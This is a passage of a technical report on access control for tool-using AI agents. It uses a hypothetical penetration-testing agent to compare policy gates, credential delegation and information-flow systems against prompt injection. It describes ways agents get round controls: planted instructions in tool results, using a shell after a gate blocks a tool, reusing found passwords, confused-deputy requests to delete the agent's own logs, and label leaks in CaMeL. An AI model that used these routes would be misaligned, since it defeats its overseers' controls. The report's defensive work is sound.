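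Asking a person for approval helps only if the prompt contains enough information to judge the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a bare "Allow this action?" reproduces the original problem. It recommends showing the operation, its destination and arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the proposal. It also recommends letting the person approve the action once, narrow it or edit its arguments. For debug mode, the useful facts are that it will stay on until someone turns it off and that the agent got the idea from a page on the target.

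### Five levels of least privilege

The policy in the example does most of its work by checking arguments. Surapani and colleagues, who base their review on 89 sources, define least privilege for agents at five levels:

- **Tool inventory:** which tools the model can choose from. The client could leave the deletion tool out altogether, which is simpler than refusing every call to it.
- **Invocation:** whether the current step needs the tool. An agent that has finished testing and is writing its report no longer needs to attempt logins.
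- **Arguments:** which host, account, query or amount the call may contain.
- **Data:** how much of the result goes back to the model. A tool that proves a database flaw can return the number of customer records without returning the records.
- **Delegation:** what a helper agent receives. If the testing agent starts a helper to examine one web page, the helper needs access to one host, not 38.

A restriction at one level can leave a gap at another. Cutting the inventory from 50 tools to five leaves each of the five as powerful as before. Checks on single calls also miss harmful combinations of calls. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where neither operation is forbidden by itself.

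### Rules over tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a working gate and a policy language for it. Each rule contains an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on the arguments and a fallback for refused calls. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern. Forbid rules take effect before allow rules, and Progent refuses any call that matches no rule. The rule for proving a database flaw would allow the call when the host is in the target list and the query is in the approved list. The hourly login limit would need a counter outside the rule, because conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call.

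The fallback can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. Shi and colleagues' default is a message that explains the refusal and encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments. This suits an office assistant, but a testing agent may respond by looking for a way around the rule, so ending the run or calling a person is safer for the most serious prohibitions.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's task, which raises the question of how well anyone can derive the necessary privileges in advance. The same model proposes changes as results come in. To control these changes, let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

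*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy refused. A solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks this for all possible arguments. If the new policy limits logins on the shop's host to one test account, it passes. If it adds the tool for changing settings, it needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

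A client can also write a generic policy that stays fixed for the whole run, and the rules of engagement are its natural source. But a generic policy decides a call only when one of its rules matches. Other calls pass to the model-written policy, which may allow them. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the generic policy does, but their published procedure doesn't guarantee this for calls that no generic rule matches. The client should therefore write an explicit rule against every forbidden action.

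Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The AgentDojo benchmark simulates banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and hides such instructions in the results of tool calls. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded there from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies, and the researchers had every update that widened a policy approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When people reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, though only 6% of updates widened the policy, so the reviewers had few to judge. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

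Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues don't report separately how often Progent wrongly blocked an action, and a task can still succeed after several wrongly blocked actions if the agent finds another route. They also don't report how much time the checks add. Bhattarai and Vu propose targets of fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked and a median delay under 50 milliseconds, but they report no measurements of their own design.

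*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes three criticisms of Progent. First, Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks on the text the agent writes, such as a planted instruction to leave a flaw out of its final report. Second, hostile tool results may cause an update that loosens the policy, although the solver's check prevents this as long as the approver refuses the wider policy. Third, Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. This matters more in a penetration test, because the agent can exceed its authority even if no attacker has planted text. Progent would still refuse a forbidden call in that case, but the benchmark results don't show how often its policies would forbid the right calls.

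### Rules over attributes

A policy that names every tool needs a new rule whenever the client adds one. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAGENT, which avoids some of this work by basing rules on properties instead of tool names. NIST covers this approach under AC-3(13), attribute-based access control, where a decision can depend on a person's job, the type of action, the time of day or the classification of a document. SEAGENT combines attribute-based control with mandatory access control, in which a central policy binds every program and programs can't grant one another exceptions.

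Each tool in SEAGENT has five attributes. Three describe whether the operation's object is local, external or physical, whether the operation reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive it is. The other two describe whether the result is trusted or unfiltered, and whether it is general or personal. During each round of work, SEAGENT builds a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others. A rule specifies a path through this graph, conditions on the attributes along that path, and a response (allow, deny or ask).

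One of SEAGENT's standard rules denies any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity. SEAGENT can therefore refuse a deletion because of what the agent read beforehand, whereas a Progent rule depends only on the current call. SEAGENT's rule would probably halt a penetration test, though, because nearly every attack on the shop application follows from reading one of its pages, which are unfiltered external content. The client would need a rule that lets a target's pages influence attacks on targets but not changes to the jump host.

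Two other design choices in SEAGENT suit a testing agent badly. SEAGENT allows any action that no rule matches, so the client has to add a rule that refuses everything else. When SEAGENT prompts a person for a decision, one of the possible answers creates a permanent exception for that pattern, so a tired tester could weaken a mandatory policy with one click.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAGENT, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. They also tested on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools, which they extended with poisoned documents. There, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded about 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the category, and none succeeded against SEAGENT. These results depend on correct attributes, which a language model assigned and people then checked. The team also wrote SEAGENT's rules for the same types of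 attack that it tested.

Ji and colleagues measured false refusals on API-Bank, a benchmark of 214 ordinary tasks, which they rewrote as single requests. SEAGENT wrongly flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. The 5.13% was two cases, both of which followed a Wikipedia lookup. They suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would reopen the path the rule was meant to close.

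| | Progent | SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AgentDojo, without and with the system | 39.9% and 1.0% | 39.14% and 0% |
| Attack success on the other benchmark | ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | InjecAgent: about 7–80% and 0% |
| False refusals | No separate rate; task success roughly unchanged | 0% with one or two tools, 5.13% with three or more |
| Overhead | Approval for 6% of policy updates; no timings | About 3 to 6 milliseconds for policy checks |

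The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the two teams used different agent set-ups and Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's attack tasks. SEAGENT's timings also exclude its memory module, which selects what the agent carries over from earlier rounds. Switching the module on raised the average time for short one-tool tasks from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds, but on longer tasks shared among several agents it reduced the amount of text the models processed by roughly a third. Neither team tested a penetration-testing agent, so the results, particularly the false-refusal figures, may not apply to one.

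### When one tool can do almost anything

A gate can check a call properly only if the tool's name and arguments show what the call will do. A shell, which runs commands it receives as text, does not meet this condition, because the same tool, with its one argument, can be used to scan a network, read a password file or erase a disk. A script interpreter such as Python is just as general. Surapani and colleagues cite the "execute_command" tool as an example of an under-specified interface, because its description includes no limits or side effects.

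Rules about the command's text are easy to get around. If the policy blocks "rm", the usual Linux command for deleting files, the agent can delete them with "find" or a line of Python. If the policy permits only commands that begin with the name of a port scanner, the agent can add a second command after a semicolon. An allowlist under CM-7(5) doesn't solve the problem either if the system checks only that the interpreter is listed and ignores the script it runs. Even an agent that isn't trying to escape may use the shell, if it has one, after the gate blocks its call to the deletion tool.

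The client can move the limit to a component that controls what a command does, however the agent words it. The operating system can confine the shell to a sandbox, an environment where most files are read-only and many operations fail. A database can refuse every deletion requested by an account that lacks the privilege to delete. The firewall can block connections to other hosts.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a check close to the resource has stronger authority than one close to the model, but less context about the task. They note that a sandbox may stop a command that erases the file system but can't determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email.

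In a penetration test, the sandbox has another weakness because it protects the jump host, while the shop's orders are on a web-test host. The deletion leaves the sandbox as a permitted web request. The client can prevent it by removing the target database account's right to delete for the duration of the test, but then the client won't learn what a real attacker could have done with that right. A client that wants a realistic result can leave the right in place and make a backup, accepting that a deletion might succeed.

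Narrow, typed tools avoid much of this. Each performs one kind of operation and accepts only arguments of a fixed form, such as a host and a query, each chosen from a list. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the list of actions can grow to cover any legitimate use, but it can't include free-form execution. They call this restriction "a feature, not a limitation". In penetration testing it is also a limitation, because someone has to build each typed tool before the agent needs it, and a tool with a fixed list of queries will miss a flaw that only an unusual query exposes.

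A client can combine the two approaches. In the invented network, the agent could use typed tools on all 38 targets and have a shell only in a sandbox that can reach, say, three hosts whose data the client can easily restore. The client would get some of the flexibility of a shell without exposing the other 35 hosts to the shell.

An agent with only typed tools can still acquire a shell during the test. If it exploits the shop application, it may be able to use its web-request tool to run commands on the host underneath. Each command would reach the gate as another request to a permitted address, and the damage the commands could do would depend on the rights of the account that runs the application.

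## Credentials the agent is given and credentials it finds

Anyone who can log in to an account can use its rights. The client chooses which credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) to give the testing agent. But the agent will also look for others, because a penetration test should uncover passwords that people have left where an intruder could find them.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

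The quickest way to give the agent credentials is to lend it an employee's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, calls this a common pattern and objects that it leaves nobody accountable for what the account does. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that the log may show that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or the agent did so. During a penetration test, the client's security staff would have to guess which of the account's logins belonged to the test. The agent would also have all of the employee's access, and the client couldn't cut it off without locking the employee out.

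The client can instead register the agent as a separate identity, with its own permissions and its own name in the logs. The client can also issue a delegated token, which is a signed, temporary record that a named agent may perform certain operations on someone's behalf. A token can name the agent only if the agent has an identity.

In a 2026 Help Net Security interview, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax separates agents that serve the whole business from those that carry out an individual's request. He gives both kinds their own identity. When an agent works for an individual, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

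A penetration test is a job for the business, so by Thakker's criterion the testing agent would act under its own identity. It is still useful for the agent to carry the tester's identity as well, because the tester's limits can then apply to the agent. If the client has cleared a junior tester for only ten of the 38 hosts, an agent started by that tester can attack only those ten.

### A token from issue to revocation

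Suppose the agent needs to read the test orders in the shop application. The harness proves the agent's identity to an authorisation server and requests a token. The server checks the request against the client's policy, then signs a token that names the agent, the application, the operation "read test orders" and an expiry time 15 minutes away.

The harness sends the token with its request. The application checks the token's signature, its expiry time, and whether it covers this application and operation. NIST points out that anyone with a copy of a bearer token can use it. The server can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key that stays on the jump host. The harness must then prove with each request that it holds the key, so a stolen copy of the token is useless elsewhere.

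After 15 minutes, the application refuses the token and the harness has to request another. The server then checks the policy again, so the agent gets no new token if the client has withdrawn the shop from the test. Thakker warns about refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. If a refresh token is stored in the same environment as the agent, the agent in effect has a long-lived secret.

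The client may also want to stop the agent early, say after four minutes. It can revoke the token at the server, but an application that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token for another 11 minutes. To prevent this, the application has to check the token with the server each time it is used, which adds a delay and makes the test depend on the server being available.

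An employee's shared password works for every operation the account allows, usually from any machine that can reach the login page, until someone changes it.

Many test applications accept only ordinary passwords or fixed keys. For those that accept only fixed keys, Thakker recommends a proxy that adds the key to each request, so the agent never holds it. The proxy should run on a separate machine, because a vault on the agent's host doesn't protect the secrets in it. This separation is particularly important for a testing agent, which may have administrator rights on the jump host. The client can also create accounts solely for the test and delete them afterwards.

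### Administrator rights and the hired tester

AC-6(5) requires an organisation to restrict privileged accounts, such as administrator accounts, to the personnel or roles it names. AC-6(6) is stricter and prohibits non-organisational users from having privileged access to the system. Both are easy to apply on the machines that confine the agent, because the client can name only its own administrators and leave out the agent and the company that supplied it.

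Like AC-6(10), the two enhancements conflict with the test when they are applied to the targets. If the agent becomes administrator of a web-test host, software from an outside company has privileged access, which AC-6(6) prohibits.

NIST's definitions ease the conflict a little. NIST defines an organisational user as an employee or an individual whom the organisation treats as equivalent to one, such as a contractor. The client could therefore give the tester's staff this status. However, the definition concerns individuals, so it fits the people supervising the agent better than the agent itself. The client would also be giving outsiders a broad status when they need one narrow permission for two weeks.

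An explicit exception is more precise. AC-6(5) has a blank in which the client can name the agent's role, limited to the 38 permitted hosts and the dates of the test. AC-6(6) has no blank, so the client has to record a deviation from it. NIST doesn't include AC-6(6) in any of its baselines, so many organisations won't have adopted it in the first place. A useful record would state:

- the hosts on which the agent may gain administrator rights;
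- the permitted means, for example exploiting a weakness but not creating a new administrator account;
- what the agent may do with the rights, such as reading a marker file that the client has placed in a protected folder;
- who approved the exception and when it ends;
- who will remove any accounts or programs that the agent leaves behind.

The client could give the agent an administrator account so that it doesn't need the credentials it finds, but then the test wouldn't show whether an ordinary user can become administrator. If the agent records which credentials it finds and uses, the client's security staff can distinguish a successful test step from an incident.

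### When the agent finds a password

NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited authority may gain privileges by finding and using orphaned credentials, which are still valid but no longer managed by anyone. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. This behaviour is a fault in most agents but part of a testing agent's job, so a testing agent's initial permissions are a poor guide to what it can do a week later.

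Suppose the agent has taken control of the shop's host and finds three passwords in its files. The first is an administrator password that also works on 12 other permitted hosts. The second opens a database on one of the two shared servers, which are out of scope. The third belongs to the payroll administrator. Suppose also that the agent can break into ten permitted hosts through software flaws alone, including the shop's but none of the 12 that accept the first password.

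| Rule | Permitted hosts entered | What the client learns about the database and payroll passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Report without use | 10 | Where the agent found them |
| Use only inside the scope | 22 | Where the agent found them |
| Use after approval | 10 to 22 | Where the agent found them and, if the client approves, whether they work |

The safest rule is for the agent to report the passwords it finds without using them, though this also reduces coverage the most. The client's administrators can check afterwards whether each password is still valid, but they can't easily work out what the agent would have found on the 12 hosts it never entered, which might include more passwords.

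If the agent may use the credentials it finds only on systems inside the scope, it can trace an attacker's path to the edge of the scope, but the client won't learn what an attacker could do beyond it with, for example, a database password. The rule must cover accounts as well as hosts. If it covered only hosts, the agent could try the payroll administrator's account on a permitted web-test host. That host may pass the login to a central directory, where a few failed attempts could lock the administrator out when payroll is due.

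Approval can give the widest coverage if someone with authority over the system answers in time, but an agent that asks too often wears people down. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one without thinking. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warns of "consent exhaustion". The agent could reduce this by asking once about the administrator password and all 12 hosts instead of sending 12 separate requests.

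For the invented client, it seems best for the agent to use found credentials for listed accounts on permitted hosts, ask about the shared server, and report anything connected with payroll without using it.

These rules are hard to enforce because the model has already read the password. The scope rule is the easiest, since a function gate can check the host and account name in a login attempt. To enforce a rule that the agent must report passwords it finds without using them, the gate has to distinguish a found password from a guessed one, and "Winter2026" could be either. The harness can compare each attempt with the text of earlier tool results, but it will miss a password that the agent has rearranged with a short script. It could also replace each secret with a reference number before the text reaches the model, and insert the real password only into permitted logins. This fails when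 the harness doesn't recognise a string as a password. A firewall that blocks every route to payroll prevents logins there even if the harness misses the password.

### Whether a right can leak

Since one password can lead to another, the client would like to know before the test whether any sequence of steps could give the agent payroll rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a general form of this question in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented an access system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or process) and a column for each object (such as a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

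A command checks that certain rights are in certain cells, then changes the table through one or more basic operations: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object. A right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. The safety question is whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands can leak a particular right.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that this question is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. Their proof builds an access system that simulates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer with an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the rights in the table record the symbols on the tape, the machine's position and its state. Each step of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right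 leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore determine whether any Turing machine eventually halts, which Turing had shown no algorithm can do.

They also found restricted classes of systems for which the question is decidable. In one, every command performs a single basic operation. In another, commands can't create subjects or objects, so the table has a finite number of possible states and a program can search them all, though the search can take impractically long in the worst case.

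The theorem does not imply that payroll rights will leak in the client's network, or that nobody can prove they won't. It rules out a single method that works for every system, which is compatible with a proof about one particular system. A two-week test on 600 hosts with a fixed list of accounts is finite, and the client can simplify the question further by overestimating the agent:

1. Start with the jump host and the agent's own credentials.
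2. Add every machine that the machines already on the list can contact, and assume that the agent takes control of it.
3. Add every credential stored on those machines.
4. Add every new network route that those credentials open, and repeat from step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The process must end because the numbers of machines, credentials and routes are finite. In the invented network with separate protection for the supplier's hosts, it gives the same 42 machines as the earlier count if no stored credential opens a new route. The payroll hosts are not among them. But if one of the shared servers stores the firewall administrator's password, and the firewall accepts administrator logins from that server, the agent could rewrite the firewall rules and reach all 600 hosts.

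In practice, the client's inventory is a bigger limitation than the theorem, because the calculation can't include a password that nobody knew was there.

### Acting through a program that has more authority

An agent can also use a credential it hasn't found, by getting a program that holds the credential to act for it. A program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user told it to save debugging output under the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

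A testing agent can turn a target into a confused deputy. The shop application logs in to the shared server with its own database password. The agent might exploit a flaw in the search page to make the application run a query on that server, without seeing the password. A rule about found credentials wouldn't cover this, so the rules of engagement should also specify whether the agent may use a target's authority over other systems.

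The agent's own equipment can have the same weakness. According to Help Net Security's interview, a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". If the proxy also holds the log collector's password, text planted on a target's page could lead the agent to ask the log collector to delete the agent's own records, and the proxy would supply the password. To prevent this, the proxy needs to check the requester, the operation and the destination before it attaches a credential.

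The same danger arises when one agent gives work to another. If a helper with access to only one host asks the testing agent to contact a different host, the harness should check the request against the helper's permissions, because the helper may have read hostile text.

### Tokens for chains of agents

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, presents a system for such chains in US federal agencies. Software without a language model, the Delegation Authority Service, signs every token. A token contains the identities of the agents that give and receive authority, the permitted actions, the purpose of the task, the policies that apply, an expiry time, and a digital fingerprint of the token from which it derives. The service enforces seven properties:

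- An agent can't pass on more authority than it received.
- Each subtask agrees with the user's original purpose.
- Policies that applied at the start remain in force at every step.
- An auditor can trace any action back to the person who authorised it.
- After a violation, there is a limit on how much an agent can still do.
- An agent can make only the listed calls to other programs.
- An agent can return only the listed types of output.

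Six of these are fixed checks. The check on purpose uses a small language-classification model, so it can make mistakes.

Under the fifth property, how soon revocation takes effect depends on the operation's risk. An agent needs fresh permission for each high-risk operation, such as a deletion, so revocation takes effect at once. For medium-risk operations, it checks for revocation at intervals. If it checks every 30 seconds and makes two calls a second, it could make up to 60 calls after its access is revoked. For low-risk operations, the system relies on a later audit.

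The first property requires a helper's set of permitted actions (σ′) to be a subset of the agent's (σ), so σ′ ⊆ σ. Patil matches AC-6 to this property and interprets it as minimum scope for each subtask. But the condition also holds when the two sets are equal, so a testing agent could pass its rights over all 38 hosts to a helper that needs only one. The check prevents a helper from gaining rights the agent lacks, but someone still has to decide which rights the helper needs.

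Patil tested the design on 150 attack scenarios and 366 legitimate ones. It blocked every attack and no legitimate step. The check on calls blocked 130 of the attacks, and the check on outputs blocked the other 20. The standard version of the purpose check detected only 20 of these attacks. The other checks would have stopped those anyway, but the purpose check stopped them before the service issued a token. By itself, the purpose check caught only three of 23 carefully paraphrased malicious requests. It also took about 15 of the roughly 20 milliseconds that verification added to each step.

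The perfect score is weak evidence, because Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark and built each type of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. Another 45 attempts, using methods such as altered file paths and unusual request types, also failed. Patil acknowledges that a benchmark built by outside adversaries would be stronger evidence. An automated search through about 2.7 million states of the design found no violation of the six fixed properties, which supports the design but doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. The scenarios cover government office work, such as processing benefits, and none is a penetration test.

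For a testing agent, the larger problem is that the service controls only the authority in the tokens it signs. A web-test host accepts a password the agent has found without checking with the service, so the agent's real authority can grow even while each token in the chain is narrower than the one before. SentinelAgent's proxy would block a forbidden login that passed through it, but after a pivot the connection may bypass the proxy.

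### NIST's ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published by NIST on October 27, 2026, sets out ten principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* groups them by purpose. Under these tenets, each agent has an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation can trace it to whoever launched it. The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes rise. The system keeps what the agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and records its actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter.

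NIST intends the tenets to work together. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. The tenets are based partly on the more than 600 responses to NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide.

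Separating permission from choice suits a testing agent because the agent is useful for trying things nobody planned. Minimal and temporary access is harder to achieve, because the payroll administrator's password stays valid for as long as the client's rules allow, even if the agent's tokens expire quickly. NIST therefore asks organisations, in its August post, to manage credentials properly across the whole enterprise as well as limit what they give to agents. The hypothetical client should change every password the agent found, including those it never used, because copies are now in the test record and, unless the harness removed them, with the model vendor.

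## Tracking what the agent reads and where that information goes

Firewalls, function gates and account rights determine what the agent can reach and read. They have much less effect on what happens to a password after the agent reads it, because the agent can repeat it in a note, a web request or the final report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states that a sandbox controls only whether an agent has access to information, and that constraining how the agent uses it requires information-flow control.

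The measures NIST lists under AC-4 mostly concern routes between systems. Computer scientists often use "information-flow control" in a stricter sense, in which software labels each piece of data by how secret or trustworthy it is. The software passes the label on to anything derived from that data and checks it before an action uses the data or sends it elsewhere.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

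Current systems build on a scheme from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The simplest version has two levels of secrecy, public and secret, and two levels of trust, trusted and untrusted. Together they give four labels:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The tester's copy of a published software guide | An ordinary page of the shop application |
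| Secret | The rules of engagement | A password in a file on a web-test host |

"Trusted" describes who could have written the data, not whether the data is true. The page and the password file are untrusted because whoever controls the web-test host can change them.

Data may move to a place with the same label or a stricter one, where secret is stricter than public and untrusted is stricter than trusted. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter level of each kind. The symbol ⊔ stands for this operation, called a join:

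(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

The labels form a lattice, which here means that any two labels have exactly one least strict label that covers both, so the rule always gives an answer.

A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. When two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if the tester and the client's security team may read one file, and the security team and the shop's developers may read another, only the security team may read a summary of both.

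Before the agent acts, the software checks the labels against a policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic rules. An action with consequences may run only if trusted data alone led to it, and a message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The second rule alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an attacker can gain from it.

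### The matching NIST enhancements

AC-4(1) covers this kind of label comparison. The enforcement mechanism compares the attributes of the information with those of its source and destination, and responds to any flow that the policy doesn't explicitly allow. In NIST's example, a Secret object may go to a Secret destination, but a Top Secret object may not.

AC-4(8) covers filters, which can check the data itself for file types, field sizes, particular words or hidden content. If a filter fails to process the data, the organisation can block, strip, modify or quarantine it. AC-4(9) covers human review, which NIST suggests when software can't make the whole decision.

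A filter that searches outgoing text for the payroll administrator's password will miss it if the agent has encoded it. A label on the password would still apply to the encoded copy if the software tracked the encoding step, but labels don't help if nobody recognised the password as secret.

Tracking information is harder with a language model than with an ordinary program, where software can follow each value from one variable to the next. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a language model mixes all its inputs, and separating them again is an open research problem. The cautious assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything in its context (the text it is currently processing), so one untrusted page makes all later output untrusted.

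### How FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

Costa and his co-authors at Microsoft built FIDES to reduce this effect. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, and one email contains a planted instruction to forward private mail to an outsider.

1. Code around the email tool labels each field of the result. The text of the emails is untrusted.
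2. FIDES compares these labels with the label of the planner's context. (The planner is the model that chooses the actions.) The context is still trusted, so FIDES stores the email text in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the variables. The planted instruction can spoil the summary, but it can't start an action. FIDES stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
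4. The planner proposes sending that variable to the colleague. FIDES checks the labels. The choice of tool and recipient came from the user's trusted request, so the call passes even though the message text is untrusted.
5. FIDES replaces the variable's name with its content and sends the message.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later actions that require a trusted context. A less drastic option is to have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the variable. A policy may accept the answer because it lets untrusted text influence the planner by at most one bit.

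Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark that other teams used for Progent and SEAGENT. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner running on GPT-4o, and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. (These counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successes and the researchers rejected after inspecting them.) The checks also cost many completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

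| Tasks completed | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES's average task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic planner with the same checks, the gain its developers report. It was about 34 points lower than that of the planner with no checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain over the checked basic planner rose to 16 points.

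Many of the failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy prohibits. The security result also depends on labelling fields correctly. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a client labelling a real network has no list of attacks to work from.

### CaMeL and plans written in advance

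CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. The planning model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels of its variables. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that arrive while it runs, whereas the planner in FIDES may open a variable and accept the loss of trust. CaMeL's restriction is a serious limitation for a penetration test, because nobody can list the steps beforehand.

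*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks were turned on.

CaMeL's security depends on how thoroughly it tracks data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, which succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL. Separating CaMeL's two models reduced this only to 25.0%, because an attacker could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong values. Adding ordinary data tracking reduced it to 23.1%. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence through a program's decisions, stopped every attack, though the researchers caution that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

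Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL that show why indirect influence is hard to track. CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program changes that variable under a condition that depends on a secret. In the first leak, an attacker arranges the program so that the secret determines which change the program skips. The variable then reveals the secret while its label remains public. The second leak involves code outside the tracked program that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

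By design, FIDES does not track most such indirect flows. Costa and colleagues argue that tracking them would in effect prohibit the agent from taking any publicly visible action after it has read a secret.

### Planning with the rules in view

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policy, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then have its next action blocked. To address this, Kolluri et al. built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA gives the planner each tool's policy and the current label of its context, and requires a written justification before the planner opens a variable.

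PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse data, relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. If a harmless email contains ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human intervention, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks when people could intervene without limit. The researchers assumed that people would approve the legitimate actions and stop the malicious ones, so the experiment didn't measure human error.

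Endorsement would help less in a penetration test. A tester could reasonably endorse the client's instructions but has little basis for endorsing pages from the shop application, because part of the test is finding out who else can write to them.

Other work fixes more of the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), the harness sets a policy for the agent's behaviour beforehand and then enforces it. When the researchers supplied the correct policy, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. When a model selected the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three groups. *SPA* (2026) applies flow rules to agents that keep working across several requests. In its tests on single requests, the rules stopped the last four successful attacks out of 949, but task completion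 fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Much of the loss came from plans that were rejected because they would pass untrusted results to tools that require trusted input.

### When the target supplies the evidence

Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) note in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that testing agents take input from systems an adversary may control and turn the model's output directly into shell commands. A rule against acting on untrusted data, such as SEAGENT's standard rule, would therefore stop the test.

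The client therefore has to accept some influence from the targets, including false evidence. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how testing agents cope with it. Five models were run against OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. A proxy altered selected responses after the application had processed the request, so the weakness remained but the agent received misleading evidence. Each of the 225 runs with altered responses had a matching run with unaltered ones. A finding counted only if the agent obtained real evidence, reported the weakness, and had a record that supported the claim.

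| Weakness | What the proxy changed | Confirmed with true responses | Confirmed with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands accepted through a form (SQL injection) | Successful attacks looked like failed logins or empty searches | 44.0% | 0% |
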